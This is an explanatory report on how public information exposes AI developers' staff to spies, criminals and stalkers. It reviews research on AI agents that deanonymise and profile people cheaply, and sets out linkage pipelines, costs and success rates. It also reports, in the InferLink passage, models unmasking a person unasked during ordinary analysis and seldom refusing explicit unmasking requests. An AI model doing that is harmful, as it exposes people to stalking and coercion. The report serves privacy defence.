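# Open-source intelligence risks to AI developers' staff and how to limit them

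## What public information reveals about AI staff and who would use it

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is information about a person or organisation collected from public or purchasable sources, such as web pages, official registers, photographs and records sold by companies. Journalists, police, spies, fraudsters and stalkers use it every day. People who build advanced AI systems at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have more reason than most to think about it. They know how their employers train models, and some can access the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Someone who copies the weights has the model. A few strangers also dislike these employees' work enough to threaten them. Anyone who wants to approach, locate, threaten or recruit them can start with public information.

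American intelligence agencies define open-source intelligence (OSINT) as intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that meets a specific need, according to the CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024). People tend to overlook the word "commercially", which brings in records for sale as well as pages that anyone can open. Under this definition, a list of an engineer's papers becomes intelligence only when somebody reads it for a purpose, such as deciding whom to approach. *A Roundtable Debate About OSINT*, an article in a CIA journal, notes that the agencies' strategy calls OSINT "the INT of first resort" (an INT is a branch of intelligence collection). OSINT costs little, and the person under study rarely notices.

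Open-source collection differs from hacking, which means getting into an account or system without permission, but it often comes just before a break-in. *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), by the security company Proofpoint, describes a July 2026 campaign in which a China-aligned group posed as prominent economists and AI figures to steal passwords. According to ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*, one message used the name of a senior Anthropic employee to ask a think-tank analyst for comments on military uses of Claude, Anthropic's model. The employee was not the target. The attackers wanted only a name that would carry weight with the analyst, and public pages are enough to find one. The campaign's hacking was its use of a fake Microsoft login window to capture passwords.

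Open-source intelligence is unrelated to open-source software, which is code that anyone may read and reuse, except that public code is one of the places collectors search.

### What each source gives away

Research papers disclose a lot about staff on the first page. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the privacy risks of large language models, is a typical example. Its title page lists four names, two employers (Purdue University and the Chinese technology company Alibaba) and four work e-mail addresses. A series of papers also shows who works with whom and since when. Some developers credit hundreds of contributors in a model's technical report, sometimes by team, which comes close to publishing a staff directory. If a researcher who wrote about one topic for years suddenly stops, a careful reader may guess that the topic has become secret.

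Professional profiles list details that papers leave out, including job titles and dates, city, university and former colleagues. They also give outsiders a way to contact staff. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, warned that China was using LinkedIn and similar sites to recruit spies, as Semafor reported in *Intelligence alliance warns of China's spy recruiting efforts*. Beijing called the accusation fabricated.

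Code repositories record every change, usually with a name, an email address and a time. From a public project, an outsider may learn an engineer's private email address, working hours and technical interests. Conference talks reveal a speaker's face and voice and, unusually, announce in advance where and when the speaker will be. *Safeguarding Academia*, from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, advises researchers to think carefully about what they present abroad and to notice who wants further contact afterwards.

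Social media accounts show hobbies, friends, relatives and opinions, and the owner controls only part of that, since friends and relatives post too. Du and colleagues point out that the forums a person visits most can reveal hobbies. They also mention shared chatbot conversations, which few people think of as social media. Some chatbots let a user share a conversation through a link, and search engines picked up such links, which made private questions searchable. Deleting the conversation from the history did not withdraw the link. OpenAI has since given users control over whether search engines can show their shared chats.

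Photographs can carry a geotag, a record of where the camera was. Removing the tag helps less than it once did, because models that read images can often infer the location from the view. Du and colleagues cite research in which such models beat professional players of a game about guessing locations from pictures. The models lean towards famous landmarks and places common in their training data, so a photograph of an ordinary suburban street may still be fairly safe. Clothing can also reveal where someone works, both in photographs and in public places such as cafés. OpenAI tells its staff not to wear the company's logo outside the office, according to *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

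Property registers can link an owner's name to a home address, and company registers can do the same for a director of even a tiny firm. Someone who rents their home and has no company appears in neither register. Access rules differ by country and state.

Data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal records, matter more for most people. People-search sites sell these records to anyone who looks up a name. The records list past and present addresses, telephone numbers, ages and probable relatives, so a stranger with no skill can buy information that once took patience to gather. They are often out of date or mix up two people with the same name, which can put whoever lives at the wrong address at risk.

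Data from old breaches is a borderline case of open-source information. Hackers stole it, but copies circulate for years, and someone who downloads one later doesn't need to hack anything, though possessing it may be illegal. The data includes email addresses, usernames, phone numbers and sometimes passwords. Defenders should treat it as public because attackers do.

Any of these sources can supply details for doxxing, which means publishing someone's private information, such as a home address, without consent. Once the information is published, other hostile people no longer have to search for it themselves.

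### Why AI staff are easy to see

Most software engineers leave some of these traces, but AI researchers leave more because their careers reward it. Researchers prove their ability to future employers through papers and credited contributions to well-known models, so removing their names hurts their job prospects. Their current employers also benefit from the publicity.

AI staff often move between companies, according to Mint, and each move brings a new profile entry and perhaps a farewell post. Some moves also make the news, as when several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). These profiles, posts and news reports let an outsider keep track of such people with little effort.

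Geography also helps collectors. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the L.A. Times in *How China created a spy network in California. 'They will try anything'* (2026) that California attracts Chinese espionage because it combines advanced industries, research universities and a large concentration of scientists and engineers. For a collector, this means an employer's name suggests the metropolitan area where a staff member works.

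How well known employees are is a poor guide to their access to model weights. A famous scientist may have no way to copy the weights, while an infrastructure engineer who has never published may have several. A company that protects only its well-known staff will miss people whom a patient adversary would rather target.

### Who would use it

State intelligence services have the broadest interest in this information. NCSC lists AI among the fields in which China tries to recruit American experts, and it describes a student whom China's Ministry of State Security told to collect information on US aerospace engineers as possible recruits. A court later sent the student to prison. 世界新聞網's *矽谷籠罩間諜陰霾 AI大廠發出警告*, a Chinese-language news report, relays an account from Mark Trott, who worked in counterintelligence at the FBI's San Francisco office for more than a decade. He says that spies comb social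 media to build a profile of a target, and that some hire private detectives to learn the person's routine.

The most detailed recent allegation concerns a technology company that is not an AI laboratory. A federal grand jury in California indicted a Russian national, Igor D'iu, for stalking and for acting as an unregistered foreign agent (L.A. Times, *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say*, 2026). A source identified the company to Reuters as Palantir, which makes data-analysis software and supports Ukraine. Prosecutors say D'iu searched online for employees' addresses in August 2026 and followed two employees from the office in early September, according to the Reuters story (published in The Straits Times as *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*). FBI agents reported finding ten handwritten addresses.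 The L.A. Times reported that all ten matched employees, while Reuters reported that at least five were linked to employees' homes. The agents also described profiles of at least three employees that covered their relatives, schooling, jobs, strengths and weaknesses. D'iu pleaded not guilty on 24 November (РИА Новости, *Россиянин Дью не признал вину в суде в США*, 2026), and the claims have not been tested at trial, but they show what information investigators believe a hostile intelligence service wants about staff.

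Competitors want much of the same professional information, mostly for ordinary hiring. Their interest stops being legitimate when they seek confidential material. OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over claims that departing employees took files, Mint reports. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Key4biz in *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, names rival companies as a source of spying alongside China, Russia and the Gulf states.

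The case that criminals would use public information to target AI staff rests more on inference than on recorded cases. Social engineering is the manipulation of people into giving up access or information. Du and colleagues divide it into investigation, planning, contact and execution, and the investigation stage relies largely on public sources. AI staff look like attractive targets because OpenAI and Anthropic each expect to go public at more than a trillion dollars, according to Mint, and many employees presumably hold shares.

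Violent individuals became a visible problem in 2026. San Francisco police responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. In April, someone threw an incendiary device at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman; the accused has pleaded not guilty. Liferaft, a firm that monitors online threats for large companies, counted a sevenfold rise in threats against AI chiefs and data centres between late February and May, then some decline in June. Liferaft has a commercial interest in reporting such threats because it sells protection against them, and its figure does not cover ordinary staff.

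| Who | What they need to know | Harm that follows |
|---|---|---|
| State intelligence services | Who works on what and can reach which systems; family, debts, ambitions, grievances, secrets; travel plans | Espionage, recruitment as a source, coercion through a secret or a relative, theft of model weights |
| Competitors | Who has which skill, on which team, and who may be ready to leave | Loss of staff through lawful hiring; loss of confidential methods if new hires or paid consultants disclose them |
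| Criminals | Work and private e-mail addresses, telephone numbers, colleagues' names, old passwords, signs of wealth | Spear phishing (a deceptive message tailored to one person to obtain a password or access), account theft, fraud, extortion |
| Violent individuals | A face or a name, and a place where the person will be | Threats, stalking, physical attack on the person or the household |

Attackers differ greatly in how much information they need. A violent person may need only one fact, and a company's office address is already public. A man who threatened to bring a pistol to Anthropic over a refund needed nothing more. Removing an employee's home address from public sources can therefore do real good against violent individuals. It does much less against an intelligence service, which can follow the employee home from the office and wants to know about their character and access as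 much as their location.

Personal information can expose staff to coercion. Randy Watt, who runs a consultancy that carries out threat assessments for companies, told the Journal that hostile actors may look for personal secrets to use as blackmail as well as for technical information. Staff can also be pressured through relatives abroad. NCSC cites a student from China, sentenced by a US court in 2024, who threatened to alert Chinese security services so that they could target the family of a fellow student in Boston. Employees whose relatives could be threatened are potential victims, and treating them as suspects makes them less likely to ask for help. Victor Shih, a China specialist at the University of California San Diego, told the L.A. Times that companies need security rules that are neutral on race and nationality, and warned that a witch hunt would drive innocent scientists to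 China.

### How harmless facts add up

Aggregation means combining facts that are harmless one by one into a picture that is not. An invented engineer, Nella Brandvold, works at an invented AI company, and five things about her are public:

- A research paper gives her name and her employer.
- A conference programme introduces her as working on the company's speech models.
- A running club's page, where she posts under a nickname, mentions her usual loop at half past six on Tuesdays and Thursdays.
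- The same nickname has posted a sunrise from a kitchen window, with a water tower that stands in only one part of the city.
- The nickname's profile picture shows a dog with a torn ear, and so does the picture on her professional profile.

A stranger can combine pieces of public information that seem harmless separately to locate a staff member. For example, a researcher's name may appear on a paper and in a conference programme, neither of which indicates where she lives. Her running page may show her neighbourhood and when she goes out, but not her name. If her dog appears on the running page and can also be linked to her name, a stranger can work out her employer, project, neighbourhood and routine, and could wait for her on her usual route.

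Suppose the city has 800,000 people, one in 400 of them works in AI, one in 40 of those lives near the water tower, and one in 25 of that group runs early on weekdays. Although thousands of people share each trait, only 800,000 ÷ 400 ÷ 40 ÷ 25 = 2 people share all three. Where AI staff live in the same few districts, the fractions are larger and more candidates remain, which gives some protection but not enough to rely on.

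The example also shows which detail to change. Nella cannot withdraw the paper, and she may not want to give up running with the club, but she can easily replace the dog picture that linked the two halves of her profile. A copy of the old picture may survive somewhere, and other details might still link the two halves.

Until recently, profiling someone from messy posts took expertise and labour that few adversaries would spend on an ordinary engineer. Du and colleagues argue that language models have changed this. In an early experiment they review, GPT-4 inferred eight kinds of personal attribute from pseudonymous posts about as well as human analysts who had extra context. Many such studies used tidy text chosen because it contained personal details, and Du and colleagues expect weaker results on raw posts. A later system collected and analysed raw posts without human help, and its developers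 could match some Reddit users to public professional profiles.

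## How scattered online traces are linked to one person

Linkage means deciding that two records, accounts or traces belong to the same person. For example, a stranger could connect Nella Brandvold's running account to her professional profile by noticing a dog with a torn ear. The running account is pseudonymous, meaning that its owner uses a name other than her own. Deanonymisation means linking such an account to its owner's real name, or putting a name back on a text after someone has removed it. In Nella's case a person had to notice the dog, but programs built on language models can now do much of this noticing for a few dollars per person, and several research teams have measured how often they succeed.

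### The Netflix Prize

Netflix released the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without their names, for a public contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that anyone who knew a little about a subscriber could easily find that subscriber's record. Using public ratings on the Internet Movie Database, they identified the Netflix records of known users, which exposed those users' apparent political preferences.

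Film ratings identify people because each subscriber rates only a tiny part of the catalogue, so few others have rated the same handful of films, especially if some are obscure. The method compared the known ratings with every record in the data. It tolerated small differences in stars and dates, gave rarely rated films more weight, and accepted the best match only when it scored clearly better than the runner-up. One later version gives each film a weight of 1 ÷ log(1 + c), where c is the number of people who rated it. A match on a film with 50 ratings then counts about three times as much as a match on one with 200,000. Rare details are also more identifying in other traces. For example, an engineer's interest in restoring harmoniums narrows the search far more than an interest in football.

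A few known details can be enough to link an anonymous record to a person. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) re-created the attack on anonymized Netflix ratings, using 1,000 subscribers at a time and blurring the ratings and dates. The original method picked the right record about 98% of the time when eight of a subscriber's films were known, and 56% to 60% of the time when only two were.

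But the old method could only compare tables with the same columns (film, star rating, date), and somebody had to write and tune matching rules for each new pair of tables. Forum comments, research papers and professional profiles don't come in that form, so most people who wrote under a nickname were safe in practice.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a linking method works. Suppose a stranger has a list of 200 AI engineers, each of whom runs a pseudonymous account on the same forum. A program proposes accounts for 100 of them. Ninety proposals are correct, and the other ten attribute someone else's posts to an engineer. Precision is the share of proposed links that are correct, here 90 ÷ 100 = 90%. Recall is the share of findable people whose accounts the program correctly identifies, here 90 ÷ 200 = 45%.

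The stranger can raise precision by accepting lower recall. If the program keeps only its 50 most likely matches and 49 are right, precision rises to 98% and recall falls to 24.5%. Researchers therefore usually report the two together, as in "recall at 99% precision", which means the share of people a program finds when no more than one in a hundred of its proposed matches is wrong.

### What language models changed

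Ko and colleagues also gave the Netflix task to language models, with plain instructions and no hand-tuned rules. Given two films, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right record 79.2% of the time. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 averaged 53.3%, slightly worse than the old method, because it often failed to choose among several plausible candidates. The gain on structured data therefore depends on the model. Language models helped much more with unstructured text, which is what most people leave behind.

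In February 2026 a team led from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, published a series of tests on ordinary posts and profiles. Its system works in four stages. In the first, extraction, a language model reads an account's posts and lists the personal details in them. For Nella's running account, the list might include that the writer lives near a water tower, runs before work and complains about noisy speech recordings. Next, the search stage turns each list into a string of numbers, called an embedding, so that lists with similar meanings get similar numbers. A computer can very quickly compare one embedding with tens of thousands of others and return a short list of likely candidates.

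In the reasoning stage, a stronger model compares the candidates in detail and picks one or none. The last stage, calibration, ranks the picks by how likely they are to be right, so the searcher can discard doubtful ones to reach the precision they want.

In the test closest to the situation of AI staff, the team started with 987 named LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from their accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. It removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts and mixed those accounts into a pool of about 89,000. At 99% precision, the system found the right account for 45.1% of the profiles, or roughly 445 people, and made four or five wrong matches. A version of the Netflix method adapted to employers, cities, schools and skills found the right account for one person (0.1%).

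Reasoning accounts for much of that success. Search alone reached 26.3% recall at 90% precision, and adding the reasoning stage roughly doubled it to 54.2%. The gap was wider at 99% precision, where search alone reached 4.4%. Embeddings are good at finding people who resemble each other but often can't distinguish the same person from someone similar.

These figures come from a test that favoured the searcher. Every profile had a matching account in the pool, which a real searcher cannot count on, and people who openly link their accounts may reveal more in their posts than people who are trying to hide.

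A larger pool of candidate accounts offers only modest protection. At 90% precision, recall was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. Each tenfold increase in the pool lowered recall by about nine percentage points. If that trend continued, recall would still be about 45% with a million accounts, though nobody has tested a pool of that size.

The amount of shared material matters much more. The team took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in the site's main film community and in smaller, more specialised ones, and treated each user's two sets of posts as if they came from separate accounts. The system had to match the sets using only the films and the opinions about them.

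| Films the user discussed in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Nearly half of these users shared just one film, and the system missed almost all of them. Someone who occasionally mentions a hobby under two names runs a small risk, but the risk is much larger for someone who writes about it at length under both.

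Opening a new account does not necessarily break the link either, because people tend to keep the same profession, region and tastes even as the topics they discuss change. In another test, the team split Reddit users' comment histories into an earlier and a later part, and discarded a year of comments in between so that the system could not rely on passing news or short-lived interests. The full system matched about a third of the users at 99% precision.

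These tests used a fixed pool of candidates. The team also tried an agent, a language model that can search the web and decide its own next steps. Given only pseudonymous Hacker News profiles, the agent correctly identified 226 of 338 people at 90% precision, for $1 to $4 each. This implies that it gave wrong names for about 25 others and no answer for the rest.

The agent did less well on two smaller groups. Among 25 Reddit users in academic communities, it named 13 correctly and five wrongly. Among 36 people who had posted in a software careers forum, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. The team suggests that many of the career posts covered generic engineering topics and mentioned no employer, project or qualification that would distinguish the writer. An AI engineer who discusses programming languages is harder to identify than one who describes an unusual experiment.

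### Redacted interviews

Researchers often describe unusual experiments, which can make them identifiable even in redacted text. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, 125 of them with scientists, in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they use AI. Anthropic had redacted some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 scientist interviews that mentioned a published work and had an agent search for each one. The agent found the right publication for six of them, and each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

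Some of the matched works were theses or dissertations, which have a single author, so the match identified the interviewee. A match to a paper with several authors only narrows the choice. Some interviewees revealed the telling details only when the AI interviewer asked follow-up questions. Li checked the matches by hand, comparing methods, timelines and team composition, and rejected a seventh match that the model had rated just as highly.

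Li told Anthropic the day after the release. Anthropic answered that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and it called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Many participants may have understood the arrangement differently. Interviewees in the general workforce group, for instance, were told that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. The transcripts could embarrass people, since some scientists doubted their own technical skills or criticised their colleagues.

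Ko and colleagues ran their own search on the scientist interviews and also confirmed six identities, though they could not tell whether these were the same six people. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports that the ETH Zurich system identified 9 of 33 scientists. Each team counted only the interviews that looked promising, so those nine are 27% of the scientists tried but about 7% of all 125.

Wen and Li then tried to identify the interviewees in all 1,250 interviews. They accepted a name only if at least three of four runs produced it, because runs often named different people when the interviewee had a common kind of job. They found 43 matches (3.4%), with the highest rate among scientists. But nobody outside Anthropic has the true identities, so consistent answers are the best available evidence that these matches are right.

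To get around this problem, Wen and Li built a test with known answers. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves publicly on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, and had a model use public facts to write a fictional interview for each. The model described employers and works in general terms, and reviewers removed the remaining direct identifiers. Thirty human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones.

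The five best set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the people, counting every guess, including the weak ones. When Wen and Li kept only the names that a model had marked as high confidence, precision for the six strongest set-ups rose from 18–45% to 89–97%. An attacker can therefore use the better models' confidence ratings to sort good guesses from bad ones fairly well without knowing the right answers.

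Several other results bear directly on AI staff:

- Profession made a large difference. Among high-confidence guesses, the models on average found 51% of professors and 6% of actors. A professor's institution, field and publications are all in public indexes and together point to one person. AI researchers who publish probably resemble professors in this respect.
- Once the right name appeared anywhere in the search results, the models identified the person in 91% of cases. The hard part was getting a page about the person to turn up at all.
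- Three models named 15% to 28% of the people with no web access, using only what they had absorbed in training. Taking a page down does not remove what existing models have already learned from it.
- Two of the five best set-ups used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. No AI company can watch for misuse on a stranger's own computer.

The people in this test had all chosen to be visible online, so the figures don't carry over to the general population, but they do show how fast the tools have improved. Wen and Li reran 12 set-ups on 143 interviews in which at least one of the set-ups had already identified the interviewee. GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, named 42% of these people with web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named 95% at its highest reasoning setting.

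Old data releases also become easier to link to individuals as tools improve. In 2006 the internet company AOL published users' search histories without their names. Ko and colleagues chose 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or niche interests, leaving out any in which users had searched for their own names. An agent with web access produced ten identities that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because the researchers picked especially rich histories, this rate can't be generalized to AOL users as a whole, but the result shows that a trace nobody linked to a person in 2006 can be linked 20 years later.

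### From a name to a detailed profile

Many adversaries already have a staff member's name from papers and profiles and want everything else. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent could add to a name. With the consent of 30 first authors from a computer-science conference, they gave the agent only each person's name and main affiliation. The agent searched, read pages, followed links to other sites and kept a list of facts that it corrected as it found better evidence. Human reviewers then checked each fact.

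The best run, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, collected an average of about 96 facts per person, of which 93% were correct, leaving about seven false ones in each profile. It took about 21 minutes and cost less than $3 per person. Human experts found about 15 facts in 18 minutes and made no mistakes. Counting separate facts favors a program that records every detail, so the agent's profiles were not necessarily six times as informative as the experts', but they did contain far more material for someone to use.

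Both the agent's design and its model mattered. When Chen and colleagues gave the same request to ordinary chatbots with web search, most found between 4 and 17 facts per person, and many of those were wrong. GPT-4o, one of the more accurate, found about nine. Someone using an ordinary chatbot therefore learns much less than someone who builds a dedicated tool, at least with the models tested, which came out in 2024 and 2025.

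Chen and colleagues chose academics as something close to a worst case, because academics leave an unusually full public record. They then repeated the exercise with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. The agent, this time running on GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. Three quarters of the volunteers said that some of the information had appeared online without their consent. Universities, employers and clubs publish a lot about people that those people cannot simply delete.

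In one volunteer's case, the agent started at the person's homepage, which linked to a social media account about hobbies. Posts there tagged cafés near the workplace in one city on weekdays and places in another city at weekends, and showed regular visits to expensive restaurants. From these posts the agent worked out the weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough estimate of the person's wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked, because no single post revealed any of this. An AI engineer whose homepage links to a personal account gives a stranger the same starting point. A stalker could use the commute, and a fraudster could use the signs of wealth.

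### Location records and photographs

Like writing, location records can help identify a person. Phone apps collect these records, and data brokers sell them with the names removed. The records still show where a phone is at night and during working hours, and few people share both places with anyone outside their household. Earlier research on 1.5 million phone users found that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of them.

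Once a phone has been singled out, naming its owner is a separate step that used to take skilled work. In 2007 a researcher named about 5% of 172 drivers by working out their homes from two weeks of GPS data and looking up the addresses in a telephone directory. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, gave a similar task to an AI agent. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone records around each volunteer's real home and workplace, adding invented leisure stops as noise. The agent could use only public web sources and could not deceive anyone to get information.

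The agent named 19 people and got 18 right, a precision of 94.7%. Those 18 were 42% of all the volunteers. The researchers had checked by hand and found that 25 volunteers could be identified from public sources, so the agent found 72% of them. Each attempt cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes on average.

A house with one household leads to a name much more directly than a large apartment block, and the system could stop early when the home was in a big building. A public residential register listed 19 of the 43 volunteers, though countries differ in what such registers show. Staff at a company with a well-known office are more exposed than most, because one of the two places, the office, is already public.

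Photographs can also reveal where they were taken. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that GeoCLIP, a model trained to locate pictures, placed 36.6% of the photographs in the DoxBench test set within 25 kilometres of the right spot, 90.2% within 200 kilometres and 98.5% within 750. DoxBench comes from *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), a paper on how models that reason about images leak locations.

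Locating a photo to within 25 kilometres identifies the city, but for many AI staff the employer's name is enough to do that. A stranger learns more from a photo when the person is travelling or works remotely, or when it shows a landmark that narrows the location to a district, like the water tower outside Nella's kitchen.

Chen and colleagues tested how well an AI agent could find pictures of a person from their name. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% of the agent's results for the conference authors were pictures of the right person, against 40% for the human experts. With GPT-4.1, 60% of its results for the volunteers were correct. Someone who knows only an engineer's name will therefore often be able to find out what the engineer looks like. These rates do not measure face search, which starts with an unknown face and looks for a name.

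### Linking without being asked

In all the tests so far, somebody set out to identify people. Ko and colleagues also examined whether agents identify people as a by-product of other work. Their benchmark, *InferLink*, gives an agent two tables of ten records each, one of them anonymised, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables stay the same while the request changes. In the ordinary version, the user might ask whether customers who write product reviews also spend more. In the explicit version, the user asks the agent to find the customer who appears in both tables, or to locate a particular customer in the anonymised one.

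On the ordinary requests, Claude 4.5 linked the traces to the person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of clue. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 25% to 50% and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. When the request was explicitly to unmask someone but gave no target, GPT-5's rate rose to between 80% and 90% and Claude 4.5's to between 85% and 100%. The models seldom refused explicit requests to unmask someone. A privacy instruction sharply reduced the linking but made the models somewhat worse at the legitimate work.

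With ten records in each table, this is much easier than a real search, but small tables are common inside companies. If an analyst at an AI developer asks an agent to compare an anonymous staff survey with a training register, the agent might name the one person who complained about a manager, even though nobody wanted to know. The name would then be in a report that others could read or steal.

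Conversations with AI systems contain many clues that can be linked to one person, because people add detail each time the assistant asks a question. Ko and colleagues masked the direct identifiers in 30 ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people and gave them to an agent with web access. The agent correctly named one member of the group by combining a rough location, an affiliation, a research topic and the timing of events. For most of the other conversations, it could make only a broad guess.

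Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, studied services that pass a user's prompts to an AI company without the user's name or internet address. They tested whether the company could still recognise existing customers by comparing the anonymous conversations with identified ones already on file. It could recognise 50% to 75% of users of AI coding tools from at least one conversation, but at most about 10% of users of general chatbots. Both results assume the company accepts mistaking up to 10% of strangers for known customers.

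The two groups are hard to compare because the coding group contained only about 30 known users, while the chatbot group had several hundred or more. Coding conversations may also be more distinctive because they return to the same project. The method works only for someone who holds a person's earlier conversations, usually the AI company or a thief who has copied its records. If an engineer uses a rival developer's assistant under their own name and later uses it through such a service, the rival could work out who they are.

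## How often a link is wrong

In most of the tests described so far, the right answer was guaranteed to be in the pool. When Ko and colleagues re-created the Netflix attack, for example, exactly one of the 1,000 records belonged to the subscriber they were looking for. A stranger who searches a forum for an engineer's pseudonymous account has no such guarantee, because the engineer may never have posted there. In that case, any account a program proposes belongs to someone else.

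### Precision depends on the search

The match prior is the probability, before any search, that the person sought is in the pool. The ETH Zurich team, which matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, published a formula that shows how much it matters:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

π is the match prior and T is recall. M is the share of findable people for whom the program picks a wrong account. F is the share of people with no account in the pool for whom it picks one anyway. The formula divides correct links by all links the program proposes.

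The table shows the result when a stranger runs a program with T = 0.5, M = 0.03 and F = 0.01 on 100,000 people. These values are only illustrative. The program finds half of the people it could find and confuses 3% of them with somebody else. It also proposes an account for 1% of the people who have none.

| Match prior | Correct links | Wrong links, person had an account | Wrong links, person had none | Precision |
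|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 93% |
| 0.01 | 500 | 30 | 990 | 33% |
| 0.001 | 50 | 3 | 999 | 5% |

The program's error rates are the same in every row. Precision falls sharply because the share of people without accounts grows until a 1% error rate among them produces far more wrong links than there are correct ones. A precision figure from a laboratory therefore applies only to the tool and pool of people tested, and a stranger who copies the tool may get much lower precision.

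The stranger may also do just as well by choosing where to look. Suppose a pseudonymous poster truthfully mentions working at a particular AI company, and four in five of its employees have public professional profiles. The match prior is then 0.8, and the same program reaches 94% precision. Naming an employer under a pseudonym gives the stranger a smaller pool that probably contains the right person.

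### What a stricter threshold can do

A searcher can also raise precision by keeping only the strongest matches, even when true matches are rare. Suppose a stricter threshold halves recall in the example to 25%, and cuts M to 0.5% and F from one in 100 to one in 50,000. At a match prior of 0.001, precision then rises from 5% to 91%. This works only if the program usually gives true matches higher confidence scores than coincidences.

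The ETH Zurich team found that its system's confidence was good enough to link some people reliably, even when matches were rare. The team split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, then ran the system on 5,000 users whose later part was in the candidate pool and 5,000 whose later part was not. From these results, it calculated how the system would perform if matches were rarer. If only one query in 10,000 had a match, the system would still find about 9% of the matches, and about 90% of the links it made would be correct.

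That result rests on little data. A million queries at that match prior would include 100 findable people, and the system would find nine of them. To keep precision at 90%, it could make only one mistake on the rest. The team had only 5,000 people without a match, too few to measure an error rate of one in a million, so the calculation reaches 90% precision only if the system made no mistakes on them at its strictest setting. Even with no mistakes in 5,000 tries, the true error rate could be as high as about one in 1,700, which would produce about 600 wrong links in the million queries alongside the nine right ones.

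The finding is good evidence that some people write so distinctively that a program can identify them with very few false alarms, but nobody has measured the false-alarm rate across a whole platform.

### Who was in the tests

The people in the LinkedIn test had openly linked their accounts. The smaller Reddit groups had a similar bias, since the academics used their real names as usernames and the job-seekers had posted their own LinkedIn addresses. Each writer in the split-history test had only one account, so they had made no effort to keep two identities apart. The team also kept only people with at least 200 comments spread over three years or more, so the results apply to prolific posters. Recall would be much lower for an engineer who comments twice a year.

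The team accepts that its recall figures may be too high, but argues that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real searches because a well-calibrated system will decline to answer when a profile contains little information. This is plausible for a random selection of internet users but less convincing for AI staff. The people without a match in the Reddit test had varied jobs and locations, whereas a pool of AI engineers contains many people with the same profession, city and interests.

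By the earlier estimate, Nella Brandvold is one of two people in her city who work in AI, live near the water tower and run early on weekdays. If only the other one has a running account, a stranger looking for Nella's will find a single account that fits well and wrongly take it for hers. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) describes the same problem in medical data, where the only record in a sample that matches a person may belong to someone else if the person is not in the sample. It adds that this should not reassure anyone much, because an attacker who happens to know facts that are unique in the whole population will find the right record if the person is in the data.

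The ETH Zurich team's figures for pools of more than 89,000 accounts have a different weakness, because the team got them by extending a straight line plotted against the logarithm of the pool size. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, found that such lines can badly overestimate or underestimate success. In their example, a method correctly identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000. A straight line would predict 61% in a pool of 10,000, but their model forecasts about 21%.

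Their model has two parameters, one for how much information the known details carry on average and one for how common rare combinations are. Across 476 sets of results, its forecasts for a pool ten times larger were typically off by about five percentage points. The ETH Zurich team's measured results lie close to a line, so its estimate of 45% recall among a million accounts may hold, but its estimate of 27% among 100 million is much less certain.

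How fast accuracy falls also depends on the kind of trace. Rocher and colleagues found that programs that recognise authors by their writing style do well among a few hundred people, but their accuracy drops quickly in larger groups. The accuracy of face recognition falls far more slowly. They forecast that one system, given a single photograph, would pick the right person out of everyone on Earth 62% of the time. Being one of many people therefore protects an engineer less against face recognition than against identification by writing style.

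Finally, some matches cannot be checked against the true identities. AOL never published the names behind its search histories, so Ko and colleagues reported how many names they could corroborate and gave no success rate. Corroboration can also be circular, because the agent chooses a person whose public facts fit the search history and a reviewer then checks for the same fit. Somebody who closely resembled the real searcher could pass both steps.

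### A test with an answer key

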